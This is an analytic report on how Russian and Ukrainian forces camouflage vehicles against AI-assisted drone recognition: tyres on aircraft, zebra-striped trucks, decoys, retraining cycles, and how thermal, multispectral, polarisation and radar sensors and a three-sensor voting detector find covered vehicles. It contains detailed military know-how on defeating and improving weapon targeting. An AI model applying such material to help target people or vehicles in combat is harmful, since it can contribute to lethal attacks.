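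Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the American headquarters for operations in the Middle East, supported this idea in September 2024. In a discussion of AI models and their data, she called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of the problem and said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane when tyres cover its wings.

Moore's remark confirms only part of the theory put forward by Newdick's publication, although he treats it as confirmation. She described how tyres affect software but, in the words he quotes, did not say what the Russian ground crews intended, how large the effect was, or whether it had made any missile miss. Given her position, she was probably relying on real tests. No other explanation of the tyres has much support, although the rubber might also absorb a few fragments.

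The tyres are one of several measures against weapons that search for a known target in a known place. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reports that Russia also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Newdick adds that Russia shaded warships in Crimea to break up their silhouettes.

### Striped trucks

Photographs of Russian army trucks painted with bold white patterns began to circulate at the end of May 2026. They showed two common makes, Ural and KamAZ, and at least two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes like a zebra's and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered nearly the whole vehicle, including the wheels. Journalists compared it with "dazzle" painting, which the British navy introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

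That spring Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles, including trucks, as far as 200 kilometres behind the front. One drone it used was the American-made Hornet, which lets an operator choose an object that software may have flagged. According to Vesti.bg, developers trained the Hornet's software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. Almost none of that video can have shown trucks with zebra stripes.

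*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, quotes a Russian military blogger's photo caption describing the paint as an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare specialist at Cornell University, told France 24 that the purpose was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting". Other reports provide limited independent evidence. Lenta.ru's *Грузовики ВС России защитили «зеброй» от дронов* (2026), a Russian news item that called the paint an experiment, relied on a Telegram channel for the pictures. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, relied on the Ukrainian military site Defense Express, which inferred the purpose from the vehicle's appearance. Newdick and RFE/RL give the fullest accounts, but neither quotes a Russian official.

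The stripes are still most likely meant to counter software, because they do not stop warheads and they make a truck easier for a person to see.

### Would the stripes work?

Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, gave RFE/RL the basic argument for dazzle paint. He suggested that the features a network learns for Russian vehicles probably include dark green paint and the letter Z. If the training images contain no dazzle patterns, the patterns will affect the detector's performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin made the same point, saying that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution". *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from his Radionavigation Laboratory, describes the weakness as brittleness.

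Both are reasoning from how networks learn, and neither reports a test on striped trucks. In the nearest laboratory evidence, multispectral wraps lowered the performance of Stein and colleagues' detector by only about 11 points. Paint, like those wraps, keeps a vehicle's outline, so its effect might also be mild. But the wraps are drab, and white stripes on dark green create strong new edges all over the vehicle, which may disturb a network more. Colour may also matter more from high above the road, where a truck is little more than a rectangle.

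One objection is that the paint is conspicuous to people. Newdick considers it useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. Defense Express, as quoted by Vesti.bg, expected the stripes to have little effect on a human operator, except perhaps a psychological one. This objection is convincing when an operator is already looking at the truck. It is less convincing when software scans the road first and a person sees only what it flags, because the person may never see a truck that the software misses. Newdick supposes that the paint is meant for this search phase. The Ukrainian defence organisation Brave1 says that a human authorises every strike, but the paint could still protect a truck by keeping it from being noticed.

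Thermal infrared cameras are another difficulty for the stripes. They register a vehicle's heat, not the colour of its paint, and Defense Express pointed out that an operator using one might not notice the pattern. Newdick is more cautious and says that infrared sensors may be unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a comment to France 24 from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, likewise says the result depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces heat.

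Developers could also train a model to look for the paint. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so, as Newdick notes, the pattern would mark the vehicle as hostile. The software would then prioritise as targets the same vehicles that crews had painted to avoid recognition.

The weakest objection is based on the history of dazzle paint. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports that Ukrainian analysts thought the paint nearly pointless, because dazzle was designed to mislead optical rangefinders aimed at large, distant ships, and modern algorithms work on other principles. The difference is real, but De Cubber and Humphreys claim only that the stripes are unfamiliar, not that they mislead a network as they were meant to mislead a submarine commander. There is also scant evidence that the original paint fooled people, according to Science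 News' *Dazzle camouflage may fool a locust*, so its record at sea is little help in judging whether it works on trucks.

There is no known published measurement of the stripes' effect. The most useful independent figure from 2026 is a count by Tochnyi, a group that studies public footage of the war. Vesti.bg reports that Tochnyi counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May whose locations it could establish. The count does not separate striped trucks from plain ones, and it probably covers plain trucks almost entirely, because the first photographs of stripes appeared only in the last days of the month. It also leaves out drones that flew past trucks without detecting them, which is the result the paint is meant to produce. To estimate the effect, an analyst would need to know how many striped and plain trucks drove the same roads and how many of each were hit.

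### The retraining cycle

Even if the stripes work, they may not work for long. Humphreys expects a cycle in which a new pattern defeats the classifier, developers retrain it on thousands of images of the pattern, and the army changes the pattern again. He may have already seen one such change, since the swirling design appeared on a truck soon after the zebra stripes. A Brave1 spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but gave no details.

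Developers have to notice that a model has failed before they can retrain it, which is hard because a drone that overlooks a striped truck records no error. Somebody has to find the truck in the video afterwards or learn of the pattern in another way. In this case, Russian bloggers posted the pictures. Ukrainian companies collect training data from social media as well as from their own operations, according to CSIS, so those posts may have helped them.

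Developers then need enough images, people to label them, and a way to get the new model onto the drones. According to CSIS, Ukrainians prefer small models trained on small sets of images, partly because they run on cheap chips and partly because developers can update them quickly. Its one figure for the speed of updates comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough examples, and then updates all the sensors remotely. Collecting images of camouflaged trucks may take more or less time.

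Developers may also need fewer than the thousands of images that Humphreys mentions. Stein and colleagues recovered much of the performance lost to camouflage with about a thousand edited photographs, and stripes should be easier to draw onto an old photograph than a convincing heap of branches. Their black bars helped even though they resembled no real cover, which suggests a way to avoid retraining for every new pattern. Training on trucks in many random colours and patterns could teach a network to ignore paint, including designs it had never seen. Newdick doubts whether developers could cope with an unlimited supply of patterns. He cites Moore, who worried that programmers would spend enormous effort on each one and gain very little when another replaced it.

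A detector that did not depend on colour would be harder to fool with stripes, but it would also have less information for distinguishing military trucks from civilian ones. KamAZ and Ural trucks also have civilian owners, and the roads under attack carry both kinds of traffic. From the air, dark green paint may be one of the few visible differences between an army truck and a civilian truck of the same make. De Cubber says that military users deliberately keep the list of targets narrow, so that a model trained on military buses does not also label school buses as military.

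An army has to repaint its trucks one at a time, while developers can copy a new model to every drone that accepts updates. But the army chooses when to change the pattern, and its trucks benefit until the developers catch up days or weeks later. Russia is also building its own means of retraining. *Кондратьев*, an October 2026 report by the Russian defence ministry's television channel, Zvezda, describes a ministry service for training neural networks that gathers data for future combat systems.

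### How reliable are claims about AI drones?

The Russian attack drone Lancet is an early example of how far a weapon's performance can differ from its advertising. In late 2023, videos from its operators began to show a box around the target and the words "target locked". By February 2024 both had disappeared from new videos, and the journalist David Hambling concluded that Russia had withdrawn the feature because it did not work well enough. Three experts whom Breaking Defense consulted for *The revolution that wasn’t* found this plausible. One of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

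The Institute for the Study of War describes a video from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. It also says that footage showed Lancets striking artillery and rocket launchers but not going after camouflaged targets. This is weak evidence of a limitation, because armies choose which footage to publish. However, they would have had good reason to publish a video of a Lancet finding a hidden tank.

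CSIS is much more positive about Ukrainian software. It reports that the distance at which drones recognise targets grew from 300 metres to an average of about 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who know the systems well but also have reasons to praise them. One company, ZIR System, claims that its module detects and locks onto targets from 1 kilometre away. At about the same time, the Ukrainian drone maker who reported failures at 500 metres called the technology "raw", although saying so went against his commercial interest.

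Different cameras could explain much of the disagreement. The example camera described earlier, with its 30-degree view, lets a person recognise a tank at about 520 metres. Recognising it at 1 kilometre would require a lens with a view of about 16 degrees, and at 2 kilometres about 8 degrees. These are ordinary lenses, so the CSIS figures are physically possible. But a pilot needs a wide view to fly and search, and CSIS notes that low-resolution analogue cameras remain common because they are cheap and reliable.

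A range also means little without a success rate, and CSIS does not report how often the software was right at each distance or whether the targets were covered. In the same passage, CSIS describes locking onto targets up to 2 kilometres away, which is easier than recognising them.

The CSIS study is inconsistent about camouflage. One of its main findings is that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. But it also says, in its list of unsolved problems, that decoys and camouflage confuse both algorithms and operators, and it gives the difficulty of tracking camouflaged targets as one reason for Ukraine's gradual approach. These statements could all be true if the software recognised vehicles under covers it had been trained on and failed on new ones, as the laboratory work would predict. CSIS does say that developers must keep retraining their models as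 the enemy's methods change. But it reports no test to support the favourable finding, and experiments on real photographs agree with the unfavourable one.

The CSIS study also reports that software that steers a drone through its final approach raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A person normally chooses the target beforehand, so this gain comes mainly from target lock, not recognition. The gain would be smaller for the most skilled pilots, who CSIS says succeed in 30–50 percent of attacks without the software. Their success rate would rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

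Statements by officials and soldiers are usually even harder to check. The Ukrainian news site Apostrophe reports that Andriy Kovalenko, a Ukrainian official whose job is to counter Russian disinformation, has claimed, without giving figures, that new Ukrainian drones can recognise a tank, an infantry fighting vehicle or a dugout on their own. A Russian drone instructor made a bolder claim, also without figures, telling the state news agency RIA Novosti that a drone with AI can accurately hit any target after losing its signal (*Инструктор БПС объяснил, как дрон поражает цель при потере сигнала*, 2026).

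In RIA Novosti's *Боец рассказал, как встретил украинский дрон с ИИ* (2026), a Russian marine describes standing still and aiming a gun at a Ukrainian drone hovering 30 to 50 metres away. The drone attacked people moving in the bushes instead. He took this as a sign that AI guided it by heat and movement, but a human pilot might have made the same choice, and he could not tell the difference from the ground.

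Andrei Bednarsky, a drone specialist fighting on the Russian side, argues in Ukraina.ru's *ИИ нужен там, где нет оператора* (2026) that the small computers on front-line drones are too weak for full AI and that these drones hardly need it. He would use AI at long range, where the connection to the operator may fail.

Physical evidence from captured drones is more informative, though it also reaches the public through interested parties. In *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, an article for the Russian state broadcaster RT, Скубей (2026) quotes a Ukrainian interview with Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky. Beskrestnov said that he had examined the data on downed Russian drones, most of it encrypted, and found names of objects such as "tank", "vehicle" and "locomotive". He concluded that the drones carried an older version of the YOLO neural network, trained to find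 these objects. An admission that the enemy is ahead is more credible than a boast, but an adviser may also want to win support for Ukraine's own programme, and RT had good reason to repeat the claim.

The names show which objects the developers wanted the network to find, but not how often it finds them, especially under camouflage netting. Beskrestnov also noted that storage on one Russian drone had grown from 128 gigabytes to as much as 4 terabytes, and took this as a sign that its neural networks were growing. That seems doubtful, since a YOLO network of that generation takes up less than one gigabyte. Maps and images for navigating without satellite signals would fill a large drive more easily.

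### Decoys

Decoys are meant to make a recogniser report a vehicle that is not there, whereas covers are meant to make it miss a real one. Both armies use inflatable tanks and imitation artillery, according to CSIS. Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian imitations of rocket launchers and air-defence radars regularly trick Russian drone operators and artillery officers into wasting ammunition. It adds that machine vision has proved even easier to deceive. It gives no numbers for either claim, so the comparison between people and machines is an informed journalist's judgement.

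Software is likely to have trouble with decoys, because a network trained to label anything with a turret, a long barrel and tracks as a tank will also label a good inflatable copy as one. More pictures of real tanks would not help, because they would only strengthen the association between these features and the label. Developers would have to add pictures of decoys with a separate label, and even then the network could use only differences that the camera can resolve, of which there may be none when the vehicle is a few pixels across.

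Retraining a model to recognise camouflaged tanks can make it more vulnerable to decoys. A model that has learned to accept a tank with half its features hidden needs less evidence to report one, so a crude decoy under a net may be enough to fool it. Decoy builders can use a net instead of making a convincing turret, and the net itself suggests that there is something worth hiding.

### A tank in the tree line

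People can sometimes find a vehicle that is hidden from a drone's camera. Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at the Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a Russian drone company, described such a case in RIA Novosti's *Эксперт объяснил, почему ИИ пока уступает оператору дрона в поиске целей* (November 2026). A tank has turned off a road and driven into a strip of trees. The drone's operator cannot see it from above, but he can see the marks its tracks left when it turned. He follows them instead of searching the whole area, flies the drone down among the trees and finds the tank.

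In Kuzyakin's second example, an operator sees that a bridge is too weak for a tank and rules out the land beyond it. He said that from 100 metres up the ground looks like an online map, and the operator has only logic and experience to decide where to fly. He concluded that no AI would match this at the front line now or in the near future.

Retellings have changed Kuzyakin's claim. Life.ru's *Танк в кустах — тупик для робота* ("A tank in the bushes is a dead end for a robot") presents it as a statement about camouflaged targets. In the original interview, Kuzyakin accepts that software can learn to recognise a tank but says this does not help when the tank is out of view. In his example, the software fails because the tank is not in its picture. The operator is better at searching, which is a different skill from recognising a vehicle under a net.

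He reports no trial and has a commercial interest in how people see drones and their pilots, but his position has been fairly consistent. In Gazeta.Ru's *Разработчик заявил, что российские беспилотники опережают украинские в ИИ* (2024), as head of the same company, he claimed that Russia was well ahead of Ukraine in AI drones, but he described a system in which the operator finds the target and the software only completes the approach. His claim about Russia's lead cannot be checked because he said the numbers were secret. The division of labour between operator and software matches other accounts of most drones of that period.

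His prediction is less certain than his example. Developers could train a detector to find marks in a field, and a simple rule could send the drone along them to the nearest trees. Beskrestnov describes Russian drones that similarly find a railway, fly along it until a train appears, and attack the locomotive. Such rules work only in situations that somebody foresaw, whereas the operator can also think of the weak bridge. But people overlook clues too. An inflatable tank in an untouched field should have no tracks leading to it, yet Russian operators have fired at imitations.

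## Can other sensors identify a covered vehicle?

A tank that an ordinary camera cannot distinguish from the trees may still be warmer than they are, reflect near-infrared light differently or return a strong radar echo. Few covers suppress all of these signals equally well, so a second sensor can find a vehicle that the first one misses. Identifying the vehicle is harder, because a warm patch among the trees could be a tank, a truck or a generator.

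The table sets out the main options. Its last two columns come mostly from physics, since there are few published measurements of covered vehicles.

| Sensor | What it measures | Covers that tend to weaken the signal | What may still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | Infrared radiation that a surface emits and reflects | Heat-masking wraps; nets and sheds that stand clear of the hot hull | Exhaust, gaps in the cover, reflections of a cold sky |
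| Multispectral | Brightness in several narrow bands, often including near-infrared | Fresh foliage; nets dyed to match plants in every band | Wilted branches; dyes that match only visible green |
| Polarisation | The direction in which reflected light vibrates | Rough, matt materials | Windows, smooth metal, some nets |
| Radar | The timing and strength of radio echoes | Metal sheds; nets made to absorb or scatter radio waves | Exposed metal corners, the radar shadow |

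### Heat and emissivity

Every object emits infrared radiation, and hotter objects emit more. Air absorbs much of this radiation but lets some bands through. *Recent Advances in Graphene Adaptive Thermal Camouflage Devices* lists the three bands that most military infrared detectors use, at wavelengths of 1 to 2.5, 3 to 5 and 8 to 14 micrometres. Thermal cameras mainly use the last band.

A thermal camera does not measure temperature directly. It measures the radiation that reaches it, some of which the surface emits and some of which the surface reflects from its surroundings. The balance depends on emissivity (ε), which is the radiation a surface emits divided by what an ideal emitter, a "black body", would emit at the same temperature. A surface with an emissivity of 0.9 emits 90 percent as much as a black body and, if it is opaque, reflects the other 10 percent of the radiation that falls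 on it. *Effects of Ambient Temperature and Relative Humidity on Subsurface Defect Detection*, a study of thermal cameras for inspecting concrete, gives the full formula for the radiation a camera receives:

W = τεσT⁴ + τ(1 − ε)σTₛ⁴ + (1 − τ)σTₐ⁴

Here T is the temperature of the object, Tₛ that of the surroundings it reflects and Tₐ that of the air, all in kelvin. τ is the share of radiation that passes through the air, and σ is a physical constant. At short range in clear air, τ is close to 1 and the last term almost disappears. The object then looks as hot as a black body at this temperature:

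T(apparent) = [εT⁴ + (1 − ε)Tₛ⁴]^¼

Suppose the plate over a tank's engine is at 320 K (47 °C) and its surroundings are at 290 K (17 °C). With an emissivity of 0.9, the plate appears to be at about 317 K. With an emissivity of 0.3, it appears to be at about 300 K, although it is just as hot. The low-emissivity surface reduces the apparent difference from 27 degrees to 10. Real cameras register one band instead of all wavelengths, so their readings would differ slightly.

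A net can have much the same effect without any special coating. If the net hangs clear of the hull, stays at 290 K and blocks 70 percent of the view, the camera receives radiation from both the cool threads and the hot metal. When the camera is too far away to resolve the gaps, the plate appears to be at about 299 K.

A good thermal camera can register differences well below one degree, so the remaining 10 degrees would still be obvious in a uniformly cool field, but they could easily disappear among stones and bare soil that the sun has warmed unevenly. A heat-masking cover therefore has to match its background, which changes through the day. *Optical transparent metamaterial emitter with multiband compatible camouflage* adds that designers have to account for reflected sunlight. A reflected sky causes the opposite error, making the cover look colder than the ground around it. If the plate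 with an emissivity of 0.3 reflects a clear sky at an effective 250 K, it appears to be at about 277 K.

Lowering the cover's emissivity does not remove the engine's heat, which still has to leave through the exhaust, through moving air or by warming the cover itself. A thermal camera may detect any of these.

### Bands beyond visible light

A multispectral camera records several narrow bands of wavelengths instead of the red, green and blue of an ordinary camera. The most useful addition is often near-infrared, which lies just beyond red. Fresh leaves reflect it more strongly than many green paints and fabrics do. Suppose a leaf and a painted plate look the same shade of green to a person and both reflect 5 percent of red light, but the leaf reflects 50 percent of near-infrared and the plate 15 percent. A common vegetation index divides the difference between the two bands by their sum,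 which gives 0.82 for the leaf and 0.50 for the plate.

No single band is best for every cover. Hupel and Stütz (2023), in *Measuring and Predicting Sensor Performance for Camouflage Detection in Multispectral Imagery*, flew a drone over a test site in Munich in spring, summer and autumn. They had laid out 13 objects, including nets, tarpaulins, artificial turf and people in uniform, but no vehicles. They scored each band with an index that rises with the difference in average brightness between object and background, and falls as the brightness within either one becomes more uneven:

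visibility = (μₜ − μ_b)² × (1 − 2σₜ)² × (1 − 2σ_b)²

The μ terms are the average brightness of the target and background on a scale from 0 to 1, and the σ terms are the standard deviations of that brightness. With averages of 0.6 and 0.4 and standard deviations of 0.1, the index is about 0.016. If the standard deviations rise to 0.3 and the averages stay the same, the index drops to about 0.001.

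Across all the objects, the thermal band was the most revealing of the six. For green objects on green ground, near-infrared ranked first and thermal second. For grey objects on similarly coloured ground, near-infrared again ranked first, but thermal ranked last. For yellow objects, red ranked first and near-infrared last. A reconnaissance drone with only one additional band would therefore do well over some terrain and badly over other terrain. Hupel and Stütz warn that their index does not always match what a person would notice.

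The largest public test of whether extra bands help a neural network comes from the Beijing Institute of Technology. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MCOD*, collected more than 4,200 eight-band images outdoors and kept 1,527. The hidden object fills 0.43 percent of the picture on average in these images. They tested how well 11 existing methods could outline the object, but not whether the methods could name it. The best method scored 0.698 on the F-measure, the usual score for this task, which combines pixel-level precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

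Li and colleagues also trained some of the methods twice, once with only the colour bands and once with all eight bands. Using all eight raised the F-measure from 0.553 to 0.654 for one strong method and from 0.149 to 0.386 for a weak one. The hardest conditions were still small objects, extreme lighting, cluttered scenes and backgrounds that resembled the object.

A better network can improve results as much as better input. The network in Gupta and Gupta's *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) scored 0.707 on the same test using colour alone, slightly more than any of the 11 earlier methods scored with eight bands. Adding the other bands raised its score to 0.805. Gupta and Gupta also found that contrast between objects and backgrounds was about twice as high in near-infrared as in visible light.

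That ratio probably overstates the advantage in the field. Li and colleagues built colour pictures from three of the bands, then discarded images in which the camouflage was poor. If they judged the camouflage by those pictures, they selected objects that were hard to see in colour but not necessarily in near-infrared. The extra bands would help less against a net designed to conceal a vehicle in both.

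### Polarised light

Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. In direct sunlight, the vibrations point equally in all such directions. A smooth surface reflects some of these directions more strongly than others, which makes the reflected light partly polarised, while a rough surface tends to mix the directions and reduce the polarisation. According to *Analysis of influence factors of target polarization characteristics*, polarisation gives information about material, surface texture and structure that brightness and colour do not.

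A polarisation camera measures brightness through filters at four angles, and software calculates how strongly the light is polarised:

degree of linear polarisation = √[(I₀ − I₉₀)² + (I₄₅ − I₁₃₅)²] / (I₀ + I₉₀)

If a smooth panel gives readings of 60 at 0 degrees, 40 at 90 degrees and 50 at both diagonals, its degree of polarisation is 0.2. A matt panel that gives 50 at every angle has a degree of zero. An ordinary camera would record the same brightness for both.

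Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Polarimetric Spectral Imaging Sensor Combining Spectral Imaging and Polarization Modulation Techniques*, pointed such an instrument at a car park 200 metres away, and the smooth car bodies stood out clearly from the concrete. They also photographed military camouflage nets on grass, which were hard to distinguish by brightness. The nets were more strongly polarised than the grass in the morning, when the camera faced the sun, but less strongly polarised in the afternoon, when the sun was behind the camera.

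An analyst who looks for any difference could find the nets on both occasions. A network trained only on the morning images might learn that nets are the more polarised material and then fail in the afternoon. The two comparisons used different wavelengths, so the sun's position may not explain the whole reversal. Detecting a net also doesn't show what is under it, which could be a tank, a stack of crates or nothing.

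Camouflage that hides one signal can strengthen another. *Multi-dimensional camouflage against VIS-NIR hyperspectral, MIR intensity, and MIR polarization imaging* reports that conventional mid-infrared camouflage is often strongly polarised when seen at a shallow angle. The direction of polarisation is also uniform across the material but varies randomly across natural ground. A wrap that hides a tank's heat could therefore make the tank stand out to a polarisation camera.

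### Three sensors and a vote

If each cover leaves some signal exposed, software could compare several sensors and rely on the results that match. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Fuzhou University in China built a drone system to do this, described in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*. They assume that camouflage cannot eliminate reflected colour, heat and polarisation at once. That is reasonable for today's nets and branches but may not hold for future covers. Wei and Du (2026), in *Nanostructural engineering presents an opportunity for next-generation multi-dimensional camouflage*, discuss a proposed material meant to counter all three.

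The Fuzhou team collected 3,726 samples, each a set of three images taken at the same moment by multispectral, polarisation and thermal cameras. The scenes included woodland, grassland, suburbs and city roads. The five target types were metal and plastic tanks, metal and plastic missile vehicles, and a jeep.

These were scale models. Near the end of the paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between "scaled models and real deployments" and plan future work on real camouflaged targets.

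Depending on type, the targets filled an average of 0.0139 to 0.0305 percent of the polarisation image. That image has about five million pixels, so the targets were equivalent in area to squares roughly 26 to 39 pixels wide. Each pixel of the thermal camera covers about three times the width, so the targets are only 9 to 13 pixels wide in the thermal image. By Johnson's criteria, a person could probably recognise a tank at that size but could not reliably identify its type.

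The system combines the sensors in five steps:

1. Three separate YOLO detectors, one for each camera, propose boxes at a confidence threshold of 0.1.
2. The software converts the positions of all boxes to the coordinates of the polarisation image. It enlarges small boxes to allow for errors in alignment.
3. It pairs boxes from two sensors if they overlap and have the same class, starting with the pair that overlaps most. It can use each box only once.
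4. It looks for a box of that class from the third sensor that overlaps the pair. If there is none, the pair still stands.
5. It accepts any object that two or three sensors report, and merges their boxes and scores, giving more weight to the more confident sensors. It rejects an object that only one sensor reports, unless that sensor's confidence exceeds 0.75.

Suppose the thermal detector reports a jeep with a score of 0.4 and the polarisation detector reports one in the same place with a score of 0.2. The system accepts the detection and, if the weights equal the scores, gives it a combined score of about 0.33. If only the thermal detector reports a jeep, with a score of 0.7, the system discards the detection.

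| Input | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal only | 73.1 | 0.873 | 0.522 |
| Multispectral only | 75.7 | 0.923 | 0.586 |
| Polarisation only | 77.2 | 0.917 | 0.616 |
| All three images stacked in one network | 78.3 | 0.921 | 0.636 |
| ICAF, an existing fusion network | 77.1 | 0.881 | 0.654 |
| Three-sensor vote | 82.7 | 0.899 | 0.704 |

The mAP figures use the usual overlap threshold of 0.5. The vote scored 5.5 points higher than the best single sensor and 4.4 points higher than the simplest alternative, which feeds all three images into one network. A second table in the paper lists polarisation alone at 73.8 instead of 77.2, with no explanation, so the size of the gain is somewhat uncertain.

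The vote improved recall most, although Wang and colleagues present it mainly as a way to suppress false alarms. For every 100 real targets, polarisation alone found about 62 and raised about 6 false alarms, while the vote found about 70 and raised about 8. Agreement between sensors probably lets the system accept detections too faint for any single detector to report safely.

The rule can discard correct reports of covered vehicles. If the three detectors missed targets independently, at the rates in the table, at least one of them would report about 92 percent of the targets, but two or more would report only about 61 percent. For the remaining 31 percent, only one detector would report the target, and the system would discard that report unless its confidence was above 0.75. Real misses are probably not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. But an army would want a third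 sensor precisely for vehicles whose cover defeats the other two, and this rule can discard that sensor's report. A designer could refer these disputed reports to a person instead of deleting them.

Two sensors can also detect the same object but classify it differently. The software pairs only boxes of the same class, so it does not pair a "metal tank" with a "plastic tank" in the same place. It treats each as a detection by one sensor and may discard both. This matters for decoys, since the difference between metal and plastic could separate a real tank from an imitation. Wang and colleagues give only averages over the five types, so their results do not show how often the system confused the two materials.

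The thermal detector failed on a metal model tank in one of the paper's examples. Wang and colleagues explain that bare metal has an emissivity of about 0.05 to 0.3, so it emits little thermal radiation and reflects its surroundings. The result may not apply to real tanks, which are normally painted, because most paints have a high emissivity. A real tank also has a large engine, whereas the paper mentions no heat source in the models.

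The paper says only that the team split the samples four to one, not whether the test scenes were separate from the training scenes. If neighbouring frames from one flight were in both sets, the detectors may have been tested on the same places, and almost the same pictures, that they were trained on. The score of 82.7 would then overstate how well they would perform in a new location.

Wang and colleagues also tested the voting method on a second collection, MID-1K, which shows people indoors in colour, depth and thermal images. They report a score of 58.8, compared with 53.1 for the best earlier method they cite. But most of the earlier methods' scores are higher on the stricter measure, averaged over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, than on the lenient one. This is impossible under the usual definitions, so at least some of the figures must be mislabelled or calculated differently. On the stricter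 measure, the Fuzhou method scored only 29.0. The comparison is weak evidence that the method works elsewhere.

### Finding an object and naming it

Many published gains from extra sensors are in finding an object rather than identifying it. Hupel and Stütz measured contrast, MCOD tests how well models outline objects, and Liu and colleagues showed that materials look different. The Fuzhou study did require identification, but with only five classes, including a tank, a missile vehicle and a jeep, which have very different shapes.

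A thermal camera would not necessarily help tell apart similar types, such as those Stein and colleagues tested. It can show where the engine and exhaust are, which may distinguish one vehicle from another, but a net blurs that pattern along with the outline. A multispectral wrap, which only slightly reduced their detector's performance in visible light, might hide much more in a thermal image.

*CCDNet* (2026), which presents a detector for small infrared targets, notes that recent methods pay little attention to targets that blend into the background and are fairly easily misled by other objects that resemble a target. On a battlefield, these objects could include burnt-out vehicles, campfires and sunlit rocks. A thermal camera that reports all of them helps an operator only if another sensor or a closer look can rule most of them out.

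### What extra sensors cost

Alignment was the most delicate part of the Fuzhou system. Its cameras have different lenses, resolutions and positions, so the same target appears in a slightly different place in each image. If a target is 26 pixels wide, a shift of 26 pixels is enough to stop two correct boxes from overlapping, and the vote no longer matches them. The system enlarges small boxes to allow for this error. Without that step, the mAP fell from 82.7 to 26.0, far below the score of any single sensor. However, larger boxes also make it easier to mistake two nearby objects for one.

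Computing power was less of an obstacle. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots, the whole process took 16 milliseconds, which is fast enough for live video. Alignment and voting took about a quarter of a millisecond, and the detectors took most of the rest. But the Orin is much more powerful than the cheap chips that Ukrainian developers prefer for front-line drones.

Wang and colleagues do not give the weight or price of their equipment, which included a fourth, ordinary camera for reference. Liu and colleagues' polarisation instrument weighs about 1.5 kilograms, compared with more than 5 for typical earlier devices, but this is still a considerable load for a small attack drone. It also scans a scene line by line, which takes up to five seconds, so a moving vehicle would smear. A faster design puts tiny filters over the individual pixels of an ordinary sensor, but each measurement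 uses four pixels, which reduces the resolution by 75 percent. For a distant tank only a few pixels across, this could remove more information than polarisation adds.

Multispectral cameras are more practical. Hupel and Stütz describe them as light and cheap enough for small reconnaissance drones, but worry more that the operator has to look through many bands in a short time. They trained software to predict from the ordinary image which bands would reveal the most. The best band was among its first three choices about 84 percent of the time, so an operator could view three bands instead of six with a moderate risk of missing the best one.

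Developers also need new training data for each sensor. Public websites have many colour photographs of tanks but few near-infrared ones. Labelling the 1,527 images in MCOD took more than 1,800 hours, or about 70 minutes per image. The Fuzhou team had to label each target separately in all three images, because its boundary could look different in each.

### Radar

Radar transmits its own radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud. An antenna small enough for an aircraft would normally give a very blurred picture of the ground. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) solves this by sending pulses from many points along the flight path and combining the echoes as if a single antenna as long as that stretch of the path had received them. In the resulting image, metal corners and edges often appear as bright points, and a vehicle has a dark shadow behind it where the pulses did not reach the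 ground.

Covers affect radar images and photographs differently. Radars used to recognise vehicles often work at wavelengths of about 3 centimetres. Thin, dry, non-metallic netting lets most of these waves through, while wet leaves weaken them. A shed of metal plates reflects them, so the radar records the shed and not the tank. A fine metal mesh acts much like a solid metal sheet. These are general principles, and good published measurements of how battlefield covers affect automatic recognition in radar images are hard to find.

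High scores in radar recognition can be misleading even when vehicles are uncovered. The standard test is MSTAR, a public collection from the 1990s with images of ten types of vehicle, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. Neural networks now identify about 99 percent of the vehicles correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained and tested a network on the same images after blacking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image. This removed the vehicle and left only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

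The network could do this because the ground around each type of vehicle looked similar in the training and test images. Other researchers had noticed the problem by 2004. Shaya found the same problem in ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger collection that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Accuracy there was 63.3 percent with the vehicle removed, compared with 90.8 percent for the whole image and 2.5 percent for guessing. This is shortcut learning on a large scale, and it is very similar to the error in the old tank legend.

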